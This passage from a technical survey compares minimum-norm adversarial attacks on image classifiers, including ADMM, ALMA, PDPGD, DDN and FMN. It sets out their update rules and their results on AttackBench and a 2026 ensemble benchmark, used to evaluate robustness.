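The other changes adapt the search to its progress. Every ten iterations, ALMA raises ω by 20 per cent if it has found no adversarial example and the margin has fallen by less than 5 per cent. The learning rate stays constant until the first success and then decays to a hundredth of its initial value. ALMA returns the smallest successful perturbation it found.

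The 2018 ADMM attack takes 1,000 or more inner steps before each update of the dual variable, a nested structure that Rony and colleagues abandoned. Their experiments did not include ADMM, but their results suggest making the same change as StrAttack, which updates the dual variable after every gradient step.

For simplicity, ALMA replaces the exact distance update with a gradient step on the norm and the penalty together. It needs only the gradient of the distance, so it is easy to use with measures of visual similarity. Rony and colleagues tried it with CIEDE2000, a measure of perceived colour difference. On ImageNet, ALMA reached a median of 0.63, compared with 1.39 for a Carlini–Wagner attack adapted to the same measure. An ADMM attack could also minimise CIEDE2000, but the distance update would probably need an inner solver, as it did in the 2018 ℓ∞ attack. However, ADMM can minimise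 the ℓ0 count, which has no gradient that ALMA could usefully follow.

### Proximal steps without a second copy

PDPGD, an attack by Matyasko and Chau, alternates gradient and proximal steps. It uses the same proximal operators as ADMM to update the distance term exactly, but doesn't keep a second copy of the perturbation. Like ALMA, it adjusts the weight between loss and norm automatically, raising the weight on the loss while the attack fails and lowering it after a success. For the ℓ2 norm, which is smooth away from zero, Matyasko and Chau also offer PDGD, which replaces the proximal step with an ordinary gradient step.

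*AttackBench* gives the best evidence on when the proximal step helps. On five CIFAR-10 networks, PDPGD ranked first among the ℓ1 attacks. For ℓ2 it did worse than PDGD on every network, with an average score of 75.9 per cent against PDGD's 91.7. An exact distance update seems most useful for norms with kinks. The 2018 ADMM results fit this pattern, with larger gains for ℓ1 than for ℓ2 on all three image datasets, although the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks were also compared with different baselines.

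Segmentation networks label every pixel instead of the whole image, so an attack has to change thousands of labels at once, each with its own constraint. In *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attacks for Semantic Segmentation* (2023), Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed handle these constraints with an augmented Lagrangian and the ℓ∞ norm with a proximal step. The attack splits the objective as ADMM does, but it takes the gradient and proximal steps on the same perturbation, so it has no separate copies to bring into agreement.

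### Attacks that adjust a norm bound

DDN (decoupled direction and norm) and FMN, the fast minimum-norm attack of Pintor and colleagues, bound the size of the perturbation instead of weighting its norm against the loss. They take a gradient step on the classification loss and project the result onto the bound. They tighten the bound after a success and loosen it after a failure. DDN does this for ℓ2, and FMN extends the idea to the other norms.

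For the pixel whose prediction changes at 0.4, an attack that starts with a bound of 0.5 and changes it by 10 per cent each time succeeds at 0.5, 0.45 and 0.405. It fails at 0.365, so the bound rises to 0.401, where the attack succeeds again. Smaller changes later in the run bring the bound closer to 0.4. The attack has no loss weight to search for, and an early success immediately limits the rest of the search.

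FAB is Croce and Hein's attack, which projects onto a linearised boundary instead.

Rony and colleagues compared these attacks without a target class. The table gives the geometric mean of each attack's medians on three ImageNet networks, two of them adversarially trained. Pass counts are the sum of forward and backward passes. Failures count as infinite distances, so an attack cannot improve its median by failing on difficult images.

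| Norm | Attack | Success | Median distance | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | EAD | 100% | 12.83 | 5,641 |
| | FAB | 89.1% | 8.88 | 27,010 |
| | FMN | 93.9% | 7.58 | 2,000 |
| | ALMA | 100% | 12.10 | 2,000 |
| ℓ2 | Carlini–Wagner | 99.8% | 0.57 | 14,494 |
| | DDN | 99.9% | 0.50 | 2,000 |
| | FAB | 98.9% | 0.35 | 27,010 |
| | FMN | 99.6% | 0.36 | 2,000 |
| | ALMA | 100% | 0.35 | 2,000 |

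With only 200 passes, ALMA and FMN both reached an ℓ2 distance of 0.38, a third less than Carlini–Wagner's. Under ℓ1, ALMA always succeeded but needed much larger perturbations than FMN.

Both papers used Carlini–Wagner and EAD as baselines, which allows an indirect comparison with ADMM. ADMM's result for the easiest target is the best match for an untargeted attack. The table shows how much smaller each attack's distance was than the baseline's.

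| Norm and images | Baseline | ADMM | FMN | ALMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1, CIFAR-10 | EAD | 14% | 35% | 32% |
| ℓ1, ImageNet | EAD | 14% | 41% | 6% |
| ℓ2, CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner | 3% | 0% | 5% |
| ℓ2, ImageNet | Carlini–Wagner | 13% | 37% | 39% |

This indirect comparison is rough. The ADMM figures are averages on undefended networks, while the others are medians that include defended networks, where the baselines may have done worse. On ImageNet, the easiest target also comes from nine random ones, not all 999. Still, ADMM's reductions are generally modest compared with those of attacks that use 2,000 passes, even though its own ℓ2 and ℓ1 runs take 180,000 and 320,000 passes.

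### Where ADMM stands in current benchmarks

*AttackBench* tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, none of which uses ADMM, and allowed each implementation 2,000 passes per image. It scores an attack against the best result that any attack found for each image. The score compares the areas under two curves of the network's accuracy against the allowed perturbation size, one for the attack and one for those best results.

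Suppose two images are both classified correctly, and the smallest perturbations that any attack found for them have lengths 1 and 2. The area under that accuracy curve is 1.5, which is the average length. An attack that never succeeded would have an area of 2 over the same range, from 0 to 2. An attack that found lengths of 1.2 and 2 would have an area of 1.6 and score (2 − 1.6)/(2 − 1.5) = 80 per cent, although its average length is only 7 per cent too large. The scores are useful for ranking attacks, but they don't show by what percentage an attack's perturbations are too long.

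| Norm | Best on CIFAR-10 | PDPGD on CIFAR-10 | Best on ImageNet | PDPGD on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | 39.3% | σ-zero, 99.8% | 53.6% |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | 93.2% | APGD, 98.0% | 97.3% |
| ℓ2 | DDN, 92.9% | 75.9% | DDN, at least 98.1% | – |
| ℓ∞ | targeted APGD, 97.6% | 90.8% | targeted APGD, 99.2% | 98.2% |

APGD is a fixed-budget attack that adjusts its step size automatically, and *AttackBench* searches for the smallest budget at which APGD succeeds. σ-zero replaces the ℓ0 count with a smooth approximation and sets small entries to zero as it runs. FMN came second for ℓ0 on CIFAR-10, with 85.3 per cent.

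PDPGD scores poorly on ℓ0, and the ADMM ℓ0 attack may do so too because it also uses hard thresholding, PDPGD's default for this norm. To get sparser perturbations, Scionis and colleagues replaced hard thresholding in PDPGD with the proximal operator of the smoother ℓ2/3 penalty. An ADMM attack could make the same substitution without changing its classifier update.

The rankings also depend heavily on the network. ALMA's ℓ2 score was 98.9 per cent on an undefended CIFAR-10 network but only 37.6 per cent on one whose defence makes gradients unreliable. All three FAB implementations scored above 95 per cent on the undefended network, but two of them scored at most 1.4 per cent on the defended one, where DeepFool scored at most 1.2 per cent. FAB and DeepFool both rely on a linear approximation of the boundary, so an ADMM attack that projects onto a linearised boundary could have the same weakness.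 An ADMM attack with an inner Adam loop might do better, since the best implementation of Carlini–Wagner, which also uses Adam, scored 79 per cent on the defended network.

Implementation details can matter as much as the algorithm. In ℓ2 tests on ImageNet, one library's version of APGD scored 95.9 per cent and the original code scored 36.2 per cent. The two versions used different default loss functions.

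The published settings of the 2018 ADMM attack do not fit *AttackBench*'s budget of 2,000 passes. The first 1,000 Adam steps would use the whole budget while the attack was still testing its first loss weight, c = 0.001, in the first ADMM iteration. Such a small c rarely works, so the attack would probably return no adversarial example. The benchmark shortened the Carlini–Wagner attack to fit its search for c into the budget, and ADMM would need to be shortened similarly. A linearised version could run 1,000 iterations on the same budget, or 666 if it also tested the distance copy in each iteration.

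Such a version would already shrink its step size during the run, a feature that *AttackBench* finds among the leading attacks. Nearly all of those attacks also rescale or project the gradient so that its length does not determine the length of the step, but this version would not, because StrAttack's update uses the gradient as it is.

The newest benchmark, by Scionis and colleagues in July 2026, does not include ADMM either. It starts with seven attacks: PDPGD, PDGD, FMN, ALMA, DDN, σ-zero and a minimum-norm version of APGD. It then divides a fixed number of passes among them, repeatedly choosing the addition that improves the combined result most per pass. With 12,000 passes for ℓ2, PDGD receives 6,100, ALMA 3,000 and APGD 2,900. For the other three norms, PDPGD receives between 22 and 29 per cent of the passes. PDPGD uses the same proximal distance update as ADMM but without a second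 copy of the optimisation variable, so the update is still useful in 2026.

DDN receives no passes, even though it led the ℓ2 ranking in *AttackBench*. An attack can be good on average and still add little to a group if the others find equally small perturbations for the same images. Conversely, ADMM could be worth including without a high rank, as long as it found smaller perturbations than the others for some images.

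ADMM's current rank is therefore unmeasured. Running ADMM alone on the benchmark's images and networks would be enough to measure it, because Scionis and colleagues' method needs only the distance that each attack finds for each image.

### Distance from the true minimum

Even a perfect score in these benchmarks would mean only that no other tested attack did better. If every attack misses the same small perturbation, the score does not change. Exact verification can reveal such a perturbation, but only on very small networks.

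Carlini, Katz and colleagues often found errors of 30 or 40 per cent in Carlini–Wagner's ℓ∞ results, which are larger than most of the differences between ADMM and its competitors in 2018. ADMM beat Carlini–Wagner by 3 or 6 per cent under ℓ2 on the small images, but an attack can do that and still be far from the minimum. The pool of seven attacks in Marro and Lombardi's tests came much closer to the minimum.

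Exact minima could also help explain why an ADMM perturbation is too long. After ten iterations, it may still have an unnecessary component parallel to the boundary, or the attack may have settled at the wrong part of the boundary. Running more iterations on a network with a known minimum would help distinguish these causes, because it should shrink the first error but would not remove the second.
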